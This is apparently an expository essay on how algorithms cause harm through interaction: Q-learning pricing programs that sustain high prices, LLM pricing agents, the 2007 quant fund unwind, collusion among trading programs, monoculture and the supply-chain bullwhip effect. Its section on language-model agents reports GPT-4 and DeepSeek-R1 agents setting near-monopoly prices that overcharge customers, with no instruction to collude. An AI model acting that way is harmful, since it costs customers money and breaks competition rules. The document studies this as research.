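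The customers in the test may also differ from those the depot wants to know about. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that affects both a sample, such as an app's existing users, and the wider population. In the worst case, the sample behaves as predicted while the population does the opposite. For example, a bigger display might attract regular customers but put off everyone else.

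Finally, the convergence condition requires a limit on ε that holds for every model the engineers might deploy, and for the whole distribution of sales, not just the average. Testing 300 and 400 packs does not establish how customers would respond to 1,000.

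## Pricing algorithms that settle on high prices

Depots that compete for the same customers affect each other's sales without responding to each other. Pricing programs are often linked more directly, because each one takes its rival's last price as an input and sets its own price in response. Economists have studied this in a simulated market where every program is a table of 225 situations that anyone can read. If reading one seller's entire program can ever show that customers will pay too much, it should do so in this market.

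The harm is a *supracompetitive price*, one above the level that one-shot competition between the same firms would produce. Abada, Harrington and co-authors (2024) offered a broad definition of *algorithmic collusion* as learning algorithms producing supracompetitive outcomes that no human designed them to produce. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) adopts this definition. Harrington had earlier defined collusion more narrowly, as high prices that firms sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. The broad definition concerns market prices, while the narrow one also depends on how each program would respond if its rival cut its price, and a table contains that response.

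### Two firms and fifteen prices

The best-known experiment comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make, and in each period both choose a price at the same moment. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

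The second firm's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped. The 1 at the end accounts for customers who buy neither product. Replacing 0.25 with a smaller number would make customers quicker to switch. The first firm's profit is (p₁ − 1)q₁.

When both firms charge 1.47, neither could earn more that period by changing its own price, so this is the competitive price (the Bertrand–Nash equilibrium). A monopolist owning both firms would charge 1.93. The programs choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97, so they can charge slightly less than the competitive price or slightly more than the monopoly price.

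Calvano and colleagues measure collusion with an index of profits:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

It is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at the monopoly outcome. Some later work uses prices instead of profits in the same formula, which gives different values in between.

| Price both firms charge | Sales per firm | Profit per firm | Price index | Profit index |
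|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 0.47 | 0.223 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.78 | 0.41 | 0.323 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| 1.93 (monopoly) | 0.36 | 0.337 | 1 | 1 |

At a price of 1.78, customers pay 21% more than the competitive price and buy 12% fewer units. Their loss is a side effect because each program's objective includes only its own firm's profit.

A firm can also gain by undercutting a price of 1.78. If it drops to 1.62 for one period, it earns 0.355 instead of 0.323. But if both firms then spend a period at 1.54, each earns only 0.250, and the firm that cut its price loses more than twice what it gained. High prices can therefore last if every price cut starts a price war.

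### How the tables learn

The programs use Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. A program's situation is the pair of prices that the firms charged last period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For each one, the table has 15 numbers that estimate the long-run profit from charging each available price. After every period the program updates the number for the price it has just charged:

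Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here, s is the situation, a is the price charged, π is the profit, and s′ is the situation that follows. The maximum is over the 15 numbers for s′. The learning rate α is 0.15 in the main experiment, and δ, which discounts future profits, is 0.95.

If both firms stay at 1.78 forever, the long-run profit is 0.323/(1 − 0.95) = 6.46. Suppose a program's table overrates a cut to 1.62, valuing it at 6.50. The program corrects this value only if it tries the cut. When it does, it earns 0.355 and moves to a situation where the highest value in its table is 6.30. The new value of the cut is 0.85 × 6.50 + 0.15 × (0.355 + 0.95 × 6.30), or about 6.48. If the program keeps trying the cut with the same result, the value sinks towards 6.34 and the program goes back to preferring 1.78.

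At first the programs choose prices at random. They do this less and less often, until each one always picks the price to which it has assigned the largest number. Calvano and colleagues ended a session when neither program's choices had changed for 100,000 periods. Over 1,000 sessions, the profit index averaged 0.85. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 when the researchers varied the speed of learning and the amount of experimentation, and it was still 0.56 with four firms. The programs had no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate except through prices.

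### The case for learned punishment

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period and then let both programs follow their tables. The rival cut its price in response, and both prices climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. From a starting price of 1.78, the rival's price dropped to about 1.54 whatever the size of the original cut. In more than 95% of cases, the program that was forced to cut its price earned less profit than it would have by holding it.

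After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices even further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argued that a punishment would produce this further drop, whereas a system merely drifting back to its stable prices would be unlikely to.

Calvano and colleagues also tested programs for which punishment could not work. When they lowered δ to 0.35, so that programs gave little weight to future profits, the profit index fell to 0.16. Rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available price would alone give about 0.12. Programs with no memory of past prices, which could not punish anyone, also priced almost competitively. These results are good evidence that the high prices depend on memory and on the value of future profits. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned genuine tacit collusion.

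### An audit of 1,024 pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso challenged that conclusion in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (October 2026). They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, switched off learning and examined the tables. The price index averaged 0.668, which corresponds to a price of about 1.78. They also observed the apparent punishment, in which the rival's price fell after a forced cut, in 1,013 pairs. Prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006.

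Then they forced one program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the other program reacted much as it had to a price cut, dropping its own price to about 1.51 before both prices recovered. Epivent and Lambin had reported the same behaviour in 2024. This is an odd response to a rival that has just become more cooperative, but the program could still be following a rule that protects an agreed price, since such a rule may react to any departure from that price.

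Following the tables through every situation gives stronger evidence. Once learning is off, the last two prices determine the next two. Because there are only 225 situations, the prices must eventually settle into a fixed pair or a repeating cycle, called an *attractor*. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, all 225 situations led to the same attractor. Prices in those pairs would return to it after any disturbance, so their return after a price cut does not show that the programs were responding to cheating.

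Calvano and colleagues had noticed the same property. In 92% of their sessions, prices returned to the long-run level from any starting point, which they took as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared pairs of trained tables with pairs of random ones. Random pairs returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, taking 14 periods on average, while trained pairs returned in 99%, taking about five. Training therefore made the return faster and more reliable, but not specific to price cuts.

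Next they matched each program with a scripted rival that charged a high price until the program undercut it, then charged the competitive price permanently. Of the 2,048 programs, 1,577 undercut this rival within four periods. The tables showed little order away from the usual prices. The average rank correlation between a program's responses to its rival's last price and the responses that would maximise immediate profit was only 0.18. Two punishment rules that the auditors wrote by hand fitted into the same kind of table and worked as intended, so the format did not cause these results.

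Finally, the auditors tested whether a price cut would be unprofitable. A forced one-period cut lost money in 946 pairs, as Calvano and colleagues would have predicted. But a firm that wanted to exploit its rival would not have to return to its old table after one period, so the auditors held each partner's table fixed and calculated the most profitable sequence of prices against it. On average, this sequence earned 17.5% more than the program was earning, and at least one program could gain in all but one pair.

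As an invented example of such a plan, suppose a program's table sets its price at 1.85 whenever it charged 1.85 and its rival charged 1.66 in the previous period. The rival could steer prices into that situation, keep charging 1.66, and earn 0.383 a period instead of 0.323.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute these openings to how the programs learn. As random experiments become rarer, the programs keep visiting the same few situations, and their numbers for the other situations are based on a few early trials or on starting values. On this account, prices stay high because neither program tries the profitable plan, not because punishment makes every plan unprofitable.

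### How much of the punishment account survives

Calvano and colleagues had made a similar check. They reported that, in their main experiment, the programs gave up only 0.2% of their profits on average, and that in about half the sessions both programs were playing a best response in the situations that actually arose. These figures look incompatible with an average gain of 17.5%.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two teams measured different things. As they read it, the earlier paper tested a single changed price, after which the program went back to its own table, and did so only in situations the pair normally reached. A longer plan can raise profit even when no such change does, because the profitable moves may be in situations the pair never reaches. The earlier paper calls its result a best response, but it also says the calculation solved a set of linear equations. That fits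 the auditors' reading, since a search for the best plan would not be linear.

The audit covers only programs that use tables, in a market with one demand formula and one value of δ, so it doesn't explain why programs that gave less weight to future profits charged less. Its main training runs also had a fixed length and restarted from random prices every 10,000 periods. When the auditors retrained five pairs under rules closer to the original ones, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. That is still a large gain, but five pairs is a small sample.

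Two other studies suggest that some programs do learn a form of deterrence. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used neural networks that could choose any price in a range. The networks could reach high prices within about 50,000 periods. In 36% of simulations, punishment made a one-period deviation unprofitable, but this is the same limited test criticised in the audit. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) found no evidence of credible threats between trained pairs, but some of its Q-learning programs kept prices high even against a rival that played the best response to them.

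The audit shows that most of its tables lacked a rule strong enough to deter a capable rival. It does not rule out that the programs discourage some price cuts, and by its own account, simple cuts usually fail.

### One table and two tables

In the audit's most important test for the argument about side effects, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso randomly paired programs from different training runs 2,000 times, with learning switched off. The average price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell just as far when both programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price.

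A program's table stayed the same when its partner changed. Suppose both firms charged 1.78 last period and the program's table sets its next price at 1.78 again. Its old partner's table also sets 1.78, so prices stay there. A new partner's table may set 1.51, which moves the program to a different row in the next period. An analyst who has only the program's table knows what it will do in all 225 situations but not which of them will occur.

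This result applies to programs that have stopped learning. When Calvano and colleagues re-paired their programs and let them keep learning, the profit index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then rose to somewhat below its old level. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original training time. Changing partners may therefore lower prices only temporarily.

An analyst with both tables can work out the prices that the pair will settle on, and doesn't need the starting prices in the 914 pairs with a single attractor. Whether those prices harm customers depends on demand and costs. If each unit cost 1.35 to make instead of 1, the competitive price would be about 1.78, and the same two tables would not lead to overcharging. The tables do contain some information about past profits, since a value of 6.46 implies about 0.323 a period, but that information would be out of date if costs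 changed after training. In this market, an analyst can calculate the whole outcome from both tables, the demand formula and the cost of production, but can't see the side effect from one table alone.

Reading the tables also weakened the punishment explanation. The drop and recovery in prices looked like retaliation until the auditors mapped where all 225 situations led and calculated the best plan against each table. With so few situations, they could also have made this map by running the programs, without opening the files.

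The distinction matters for regulators. If programs keep prices high by threatening each other, a regulator could look for the threats and ban them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that if high prices instead depend on which programs happened to train together, new entrants, changes of partner or retraining would disrupt those prices, at least until the programs adapt.

### Petrol stations in Germany

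*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2024) examined petrol stations in Germany as pricing software spread. It compared stations' profit margins before and after adoption, taking into account whether nearby competitors had also adopted the software. According to Frick's summary, average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted it too, but did not change significantly when a station adopted it alone. The increase built up over about two years.

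An inspector who examined only one station's software could not have told which of these outcomes to expect. But the study does not show how the increase came about. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) point out in *Beyond Human Intervention* that such field studies cannot separate the effect of collusive strategies from that of better pricing models introduced at the same time. The results for lone adopters count somewhat against better pricing models as the explanation, since software that judged demand better should have raised their margins too.

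The stations were probably not running anything like the simulated tables in live competition. Pump prices changed about once an hour. At that pace, the million or so periods that Calvano's programs needed would take more than a century, and Frick's faster networks would need about six years.

### Pricing agents built on language models

Language models can already follow a general instruction to set prices, so they avoid the long training period. Fish and colleagues placed two agents running GPT-4 in a market with the same form of demand as Calvano's. In each period, an agent saw prices from up to 100 past periods, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written the period before. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or that its rival was a computer.

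The researchers tested two versions of these instructions, with 21 runs of 300 periods for each. One version repeated that profit was the main goal. The other added that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to substantially higher ones, with total profits close to those of a monopoly. When asked, agents given the first version confirmed that lower prices sell more, so the difference did not come from missing information. Neither version contained an instruction to collude. Fish and colleagues report that the main results also hold for a newer model, GPT-5.2.

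They then tested one possible cause by editing the agents' notes. They returned to an early period of a run, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Across 3,024 such trials, prices rose by an average of 0.039 on the scale where a unit costs 1. This is an intervention in the sense used for neural networks, although it changes the text the model reads rather than its activations. It is good evidence that worries about price wars affect the agents' choices, but the rise is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so much of their behaviour remains unexplained.

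Later experiments tested agents against different rivals. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents built on DeepSeek-R1, a model with publicly available weights, and made them patient or impatient by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

| Agents in the market | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
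| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The patient agent had the same kind of model and the same goal whether prices ended up 22% or 2% above the competitive level. But differences between rivals do not always protect customers. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one, prices still rose by 21%, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Fish and colleagues also found that prices stayed high when the firms used different pricing agents, so the outcome seems to depend on how the rivals differ.

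Keppo and colleagues did not try to identify how the agents coordinate. They argue that present methods, including mechanistic interpretability, cannot fully explain such models, and that competition authorities should measure prices because high prices are what harm customers. Measuring prices would reveal the harm after it occurred, but predicting it would require knowing who else was in the market. Prices rose when the number of patient agents went from two to three, but the increase almost disappeared with five.

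## Trading programs whose harm depends on other traders

When a large fund sells shares in a hurry, their price falls. This can harm investors who own the same shares but have never dealt with the fund. Something like this seems to have happened in the second week of August 2007 to some of the most successful US hedge funds (private investment funds that often trade with borrowed money). The press reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month so far, almost all at funds that chose their shares by computer model.

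Those funds keep their models secret, so *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulates a simple strategy of the same general kind and studies its losses.

### Buying losers and selling winners

The strategy, which Khandani and Lo call contrarian, buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. Selling short means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later, at a profit if the price has fallen. With N shares to choose from, the weight on share i is

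wᵢ = −(1/N)(Rᵢ − Rₘ)

where Rᵢ is that share's return yesterday and Rₘ is the average return of all N. Suppose four shares returned +3%, +1%, −1% and −3%. A fund with $100m on each side would short $75m of the first and $25m of the second, and buy $25m of the third and $75m of the fourth. If the two winners then fall by 1% and the two losers rise by 1%, the fund makes $2m. A general rise or fall in the market mostly cancels out, so traders call such a fund *market-neutral*.

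A share price often falls because somebody needs cash quickly, not because the company is worth less, so such falls tend to reverse. A fund that buys from that seller steadies the price and profits when the price recovers. The strategy loses money when prices keep moving the same way, as they do if the selling goes on for days.

Borrowing multiplies a fund's returns. A profit of $2m is a return of 2% for a fund that put up $100m of its own money, but 8% for one that put up $25m. The usual leverage ratio counts both long and short positions, so these funds have leverage of 2:1 and 8:1.

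Khandani and Lo had reason to think that funds had been borrowing more. The strategy's average daily return before trading costs fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006, while the money in similar funds grew. A fund would have needed leverage of nearly 8:1 in 2006 to match the return it could get with 2:1 in 1998. The 8:1 figure is an estimate of need, because Khandani and Lo could not see what funds actually borrowed.

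| August 2007 | Strategy at 2:1 | Strategy at 8:1 | S&P 500 share index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

In 2006 the strategy's daily returns at 2:1 leverage had a standard deviation of 0.52%, so three such losses in a row were extraordinary. Yet a fund at 8:1 that restored its positions to the same size every morning would have lost less than 2% from Monday to Friday. If it had closed its positions on Thursday evening, it would have lost about a quarter of its capital and missed the recovery.

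### How one sale could spread

Khandani and Lo's unwind hypothesis begins with a single large investor closing a market-neutral portfolio in a hurry. They suspect the investor was a fund or bank trading desk that needed cash after losing money on mortgages and other credit. If the investor owned share A and had shorted share B, it had to sell A and buy back B. That would push A's price down and B's up, and any other fund with the same two positions would lose money on both, even though nothing had happened to either company.

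Leverage then turns losses into more selling. If the shares it owns fall by 2% and the shares it has shorted rise by 2%, the fund with $25m of its own money and $100m on each side loses $4m. Its positions still total $200m, but its capital is now $21m, so its leverage has risen to 9.5:1. To get back to 8:1, it must shrink its positions to $168m, which takes $32m of trades, all in the same direction as the first investor's.

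On this account, the first sale caused Tuesday's and Wednesday's losses, and other funds cutting their risk caused Thursday's. Each of those funds was acting prudently, and some had to do so because of limits set by their lenders. By Friday the selling had ended and prices rebounded.

Several facts fit this explanation. The share index rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so ordinary investors were probably not the sellers. The rebound suggests that the earlier price moves did not reflect news about companies. Some of the worst losses were in shares of medium-sized companies. These would have suited such funds best, because the largest companies' shares offered little profit and the smallest companies' shares were hard to trade in bulk.

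All of this evidence is indirect, and the simulated strategy belonged to no actual fund. Khandani and Lo (2008) added better evidence in a second paper, using records of about 805 million trades from July to September 2007. They simulated portfolios built on well-known measures, such as a company's book value relative to its share price, and found signs that investors had been closing such portfolios since July. They traced one burst of selling to 45 minutes on 1 August and a longer one to the morning of Monday 6 August, a day before the daily figures showed a loss. They also found that a simple market-making strategy, which stands ready to buy from sellers and sell to buyers, lost money that week but not before or after. They inferred that some market makers had withdrawn their capital starting on 8 August, leaving fewer buyers for what the funds had to sell.

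The trading records give the time, price and size of each trade but not who made it. There is a good case that selling spread among similar portfolios, but we can only guess who sold first and why. Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses speculative.

### One fund's model in August 2007

The contrarian formula fits on one line, so an analyst could read all of it without special tools. The analyst could then list every share the fund would buy and work out that the fund would lose money if prices kept moving the same way. With the fund's loan agreements as well, the analyst could calculate how large a loss would force it to sell. Lenders and risk managers set those loss limits, which may not have been in the model.

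The analyst would still not know how many other funds held the same shares, how close those funds were to their own limits, or whether market makers would keep trading, all of which affected how far prices fell. An earlier crisis had barely affected a strategy using the same formula. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management began to collapse. On the day that fund lost $550m, the simulated strategy made 1.04%. Khandani and Lo suggest three differences, none of which is in the formula: in 1998 less money followed such strategies, fewer investors combined them with bets on credit, and funds borrowed less.

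A manager who read a model built from standard parts could have guessed that others had built something similar, because many funds looked for patterns in the same historical data and used the same few commercial risk models. But the model would not have shown how much money those others controlled, and before 6 August few people realised how crowded the field had become. In 2007, Khandani and Lo wrote that some professionals already knew what had happened. A year later, they thought that even those directly involved, who had full access to their own models, might not have understood the wider situation.

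### Two speculators who learn

In August 2007 the harm came from funds selling together. Programs that learn to trade can also harm other investors by holding back together, according to Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. They simulated a market with a new asset in each period, worth v, which averages 1. Two speculators know v. Noise traders buy or sell for reasons unrelated to it. A third group, the *information-insensitive investors*, buy more when the price is below 1 and less when it is above, whatever the asset is worth this time. A market maker sees the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders and sets a price

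p = 1 + λ(x₁ + x₂ + u)

where x₁ and x₂ are the speculators' orders, u is the noise traders' order, and λ is how far each unit ordered moves the price. A speculator's profit is (v − p)x. Ordering more brings more units but a worse price, for the other speculator as well. In the study's main setting λ is close to 0.002, which gives the following results when the asset is worth 2 and noise traders happen to order nothing.

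| Speculators' orders | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive: 167 each | 1.67 | 55.6 each |
| Like a cartel: 125 each | 1.50 | 62.5 each |
| One orders 187.5, the other 125 | 1.625 | 70.3 and 46.9 |

The speculators earn the most together when both order little, though either could earn more for one period by ordering more. Small orders also leave the price further from the asset's value of 2, which makes the market less efficient and costs the people on the other side of the trades money.

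Dou and colleagues gave each of the two speculators a Q-learning program, which learns by the same trial-and-error rule as the pricing programs. Each program's table has a row for every combination of last period's price, last period's value and the current value, with 15 possible orders in each row, for a total of 3,100 rows and 46,500 numbers. Neither program sees the other's orders. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, each lasting until neither program's choices had changed for a million periods.

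### Punishment and over-pruning

The programs reached high profits in two ways. The first is a *price-trigger strategy*, in which both programs order cautiously as long as the last price was close to what cautious orders would produce. If the price strays too far, both order aggressively for a while and earn less. This strategy works only if prices reveal what the speculators ordered, which requires little noise trading and many information-insensitive investors. When such investors are few, the market maker relies on the orders to guess the asset's value. Speculators must then hide their knowledge by keeping their orders small relative to the noise, so the price reveals little about those orders.

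The researchers tested for this route by adding a surprise order from the noise traders. When the surprise was 0.25% of a speculator's usual order, the programs did not react on average. Surprises of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% each triggered similarly aggressive trading in the next period. When the researchers removed last period's price from the programs' tables, the extra profit disappeared.

An earlier audit of pricing programs found that a reaction of this kind need not deter a capable rival. Punishment is more plausible here because the trading programs' response has a threshold, but Dou and colleagues concede that the programs' behaviour does not fully meet the theoretical standard for a self-enforcing arrangement. Their numerical checks found no small deviation that would be profitable, but did not rule out that a more elaborate plan could exploit the programs.

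The second route, *over-pruning bias*, needs no punishment. Suppose, ignoring future periods, that a cautious order earns 40 or 60 with equal chance and an aggressive one earns 15 or 95. The aggressive order earns more on average, 55 compared with 50. Suppose the program estimates each order's value by giving the latest result a weight of one half (the study's main setting is 1%). If its estimate for the aggressive order is 55 and the order then earns 15, the estimate drops to 35. The estimate for the cautious order cannot fall below 40, so once random experiments stop, the program never tries the aggressive order again and never corrects its low estimate. If the aggressive order had earned 95 instead, its estimate would have risen to 75, but the program would have kept using the order until low results brought the estimate down.

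The programs therefore correct overestimates caused by good luck but not underestimates caused by bad luck, which biases them against the orders with the most variable results. Aggressive orders are the most exposed to noise traders who happen to buy at the same time. When both programs abandon these orders, each gains because the other trades less aggressively. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity". They found it when noise trading was heavy, and also when there were few information-insensitive investors, whatever the level of noise.

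With little noise, the programs' profits averaged about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. This was only about 10% more than they would have earned under competition, because informed speculators profit from their knowledge either way. If both speculators place equal orders, profits at that level imply a price of about 1.58 for an asset worth 2, an error a quarter larger than under competition. Each speculator earned about 54 per period, almost all of it from the information-insensitive investors. With heavy noise, the speculators earned about the same, but noise traders bore 20 of the 108 that they and the investors lost together.

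Adding speculators brought prices closer to value in both markets. In the quiet market, the collusive share of profits also fell once there were four or more speculators. In the noisy market, the March 2025 draft reports that this share rose as speculators were added, although its own theory predicts a fall. It is therefore unclear whether more competitors would remove the problem there.

The study is a proof of concept, as Dou and colleagues say, and real trading programs may not use Q-learning. The programs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle across all the experiments, in a market whose rules never changed.

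### What one program's table contains

An analyst could find the price-trigger strategy in a single program's table. Among rows with the same current value, a cautious order would have the highest number if the previous price was ordinary, and an aggressive order would have the highest number if it was extreme. As with the pricing programs, whether that rule keeps profits high depends on the rival's table.

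Over-pruning leaves a much less distinctive trace. The table would contain low values for aggressive orders, but it would also contain low values if those orders really were unprofitable. To tell the difference, the analyst would have to know what the orders would earn now, which depends on the rival and the noise traders. A full training log would help, since it might show that the program stopped placing those orders after a few bad results.

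Whether an order counts as cautious also depends on the market, just as overcharging depended on costs. A cartel member would place an order of 125 when λ is 1/500, but the same order would be competitive if information-insensitive investors were less responsive and λ were 1/375.

### Whether to call it collusion

Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the study's use of the word "collusion". He wrote that colluding means having a secret agreement, with a suggestion of wrongdoing, yet according to the abstract there was no "agreement, communication, or intent". He counted 322 uses of the word and its variants in 44 pages.

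Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour and explicitly set aside intent, which legal definitions usually emphasise. They say agents collude if together they earn more than they would in competition, and if each could gain temporarily at the others' expense by deviating. Both conditions can hold without any agreement, so the term is not contradictory as they use it. The complaint about wrongdoing remains, because readers still take the word in its ordinary sense. Fortune (2025), for example, reported that the programs formed "price-fixing cartels".

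Brown's objection is strongest against over-pruning, where two programs have each wrongly given up on a profitable order. They satisfy the definition of collusion, but neither is responding to the other, so they would fail Harrington's narrower test, which requires rewards and punishments. The investors who trade with them lose money whether or not the behavior counts as collusion.

### When many firms use one model

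Dou and colleagues gave both speculators the same algorithm with the same settings. They say this similarity helps collusion but isn't necessary for it, and they expect it to be common because trading firms build on similar underlying models. Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers *algorithmic monoculture*. It can do harm without a sudden shock like the one in August 2007, even when the shared algorithm is better than what it replaced.

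In a hypothetical example, two clinics each want to hire a pharmacist from the same three applicants, one good and two equally poor. Each clinic's own interviewers rank the good applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. A commercial model is more accurate, ranking the good applicant first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%. A coin toss decides which clinic chooses first, and the other hires whichever of the remaining two applicants it ranks higher.

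| How the clinics rank applicants | Chance that each clinic hires the good applicant | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own interviewers | 44% | 88% |
| One uses the model, the other its interviewers | 50.5% with the model, 40.5% without | 91% |
| Both use the model | 42.5% | 85% |

Each clinic improves its chances by switching to the model, whatever the other does, but if both switch, both do worse than if neither had. When the first clinic overlooks a good applicant, a separate interviewer at the second would judge that applicant afresh, but a second clinic using the same model repeats the mistake.

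Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that this can happen under fairly general assumptions about errors in rankings. An auditor who examined the model's internals would correctly find that it was more accurate than the interviewers. But the decline from 88% to 85% comes from the second clinic's decision to buy the model.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found that when decision-makers trained models on the same data, the same people were reliably more likely to be turned down by all of them. Sharing a large pre-trained model had less consistent effects. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, 2023) analysed a market in which many employers used the same algorithm. The employers generally hired worse applicants than they would have without a shared algorithm, but more applicants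 got their first choice of job. Whether monoculture counts as harmful therefore depends partly on whose outcomes one measures.

Using different algorithms does not always protect traders from each other either. In Dou and colleagues' noisy market, a speculator whose program forgot old results more slowly, and so learned more accurately, could profit at the expense of a cruder rival. When both used the most accurate version, they earned less than a pair of cruder programs did, and everyone trading against them benefited. Two funds with entirely different networks may also own the same shares, and a forced sale by one will hurt the other just as much as if they shared software, so an auditor looking for crowding has to compare their holdings.

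## Ordering rules that amplify demand swings along a supply chain

Firms in a supply chain affect each other through their orders, and an ordering rule that suits one firm can cause trouble for its suppliers. Babies use nappies at a steady rate, and managers at Procter & Gamble noticed that shop sales of Pampers varied only moderately. But distributors' orders varied more, and the company's own orders for materials varied more still, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*. The company called this growth in variation the *bullwhip effect*. Hewlett-Packard found the same pattern in orders for its printers and the chips inside them.

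These swings make suppliers pay for overtime, spare capacity and extra storage. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) cites trade estimates of 12.5% to 25% for the excess costs. A shop's ordering program counts only the shop's own surplus and shortages, so the supplier's overtime is a side effect of its orders.

### A rule for ordering nappies

In an invented example, a shop sells about 100 packs of nappies a day and waits two days for a delivery. Each morning its program applies one rule:

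order enough to bring stock, including packs already on order, up to 2 × (average daily sales over the last 5 days)

The target is twice average daily sales so that it covers sales during the wait, and the program updates the average because demand may be changing. Sales are 100 packs a day until one busy day, when customers buy 110. The average rises to 102 and the target from 200 to 204, so the shop orders 114 packs, 110 to replace what it sold and 4 to reach the new target. Five days later the busy day drops out of the average, the target returns to 200, and the shop orders 96 packs, 4 fewer than it sold that day.

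A wholesaler applies the same rule to the shop's orders, and a distributor applies it to the wholesaler's.

| Who is ordering | First order after the busy day | 5 days later | 10 days later | 15 days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 114 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Wholesaler | 120 | 89 | 102 | 100 |
| Distributor | 127 | 76 | 107 | 99 |
| Distributor, if all three firms average the shop's sales | 122 | 88 | 100 | 100 |

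After customers bought ten extra packs on one day, the distributor's orders ranged from 76 to 127. The shop has no effect on what its customers buy, unlike the depot that retrained on sales its own displays had caused.

### How much the orders vary

Real sales vary every day. If the delivery time is L days and the program averages p days of sales, the rule amounts to

today's order = (1 + L/p) × yesterday's sales − (L/p) × sales p days before that

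When sales on different days are independent, the variance of the orders is (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² times the variance of sales. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, analysed this growth, and their companion book chapter, *The Bullwhip Effect*, gives the general result as a lower bound:

Var(orders) / Var(sales) ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With L = 2 and p = 5, the bound is 2.12, which is exact for the shop's rule. Orders can vary more if the target also includes a safety margin that the shop keeps re-estimating from its forecast errors. The proof assumes that the shop can return packs at no cost whenever the rule calls for a negative order, though simulations by Chen and colleagues suggest that this makes little difference. Correlation between consecutive days' sales can also change the bound, but a correlation of 0.5 lowers it only to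 2.09.

If the three firms do not share sales data, their ratios multiply, and the distributor's orders have at least 2.12³, or about 9.5, times the variance of the shop's sales. If all three base their forecasts on the shop's sales, their delivery times add up. With L = 6, the formula gives a ratio of 6.28, so sharing data reduces the amplification but does not remove it.

With three identical rules and no sharing, the figure is about 13.5. The shop's order falls on the same day that the earlier large order drops out of the wholesaler's average, so the wholesaler cuts its own order for both reasons.

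An analyst who read the shop's rule could calculate the 2.12, because the rule contains both L and p. Some of the amplification is visible in a single policy. But the rule does not show how many firms stand between the shop and the factory, or what rules they use. If the shop bought directly from the factory, the factory would face 2.12 times the variance of sales, and with two more firms in between it would face at least 9.5 times.

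The rule is also reasonable for each firm. Chen and colleagues report that firms, including a large US retailer they worked with, often use rules of this form. If every firm kept a fixed target, each would order exactly what it had just sold and there would be no amplification, but a shop with a fixed target would run short when demand grew. The delay multiplies every change in the forecast by L, and each further firm amplifies the result. With next-day delivery (L = 1), the ratio would be 1.48 after one firm and at least 3.2 after three.

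Forecast accuracy doesn't reliably indicate how a forecasting method will affect suppliers. Exponential smoothing, another common method, gives each day less weight the older it is. When Chen and colleagues set the two methods to be equally accurate, smoothing produced more variable orders. For this shop, the ratio would be 2.87 instead of 2.12, but an engineer comparing forecast errors would see no difference.

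### Four reasons for sensible firms to amplify

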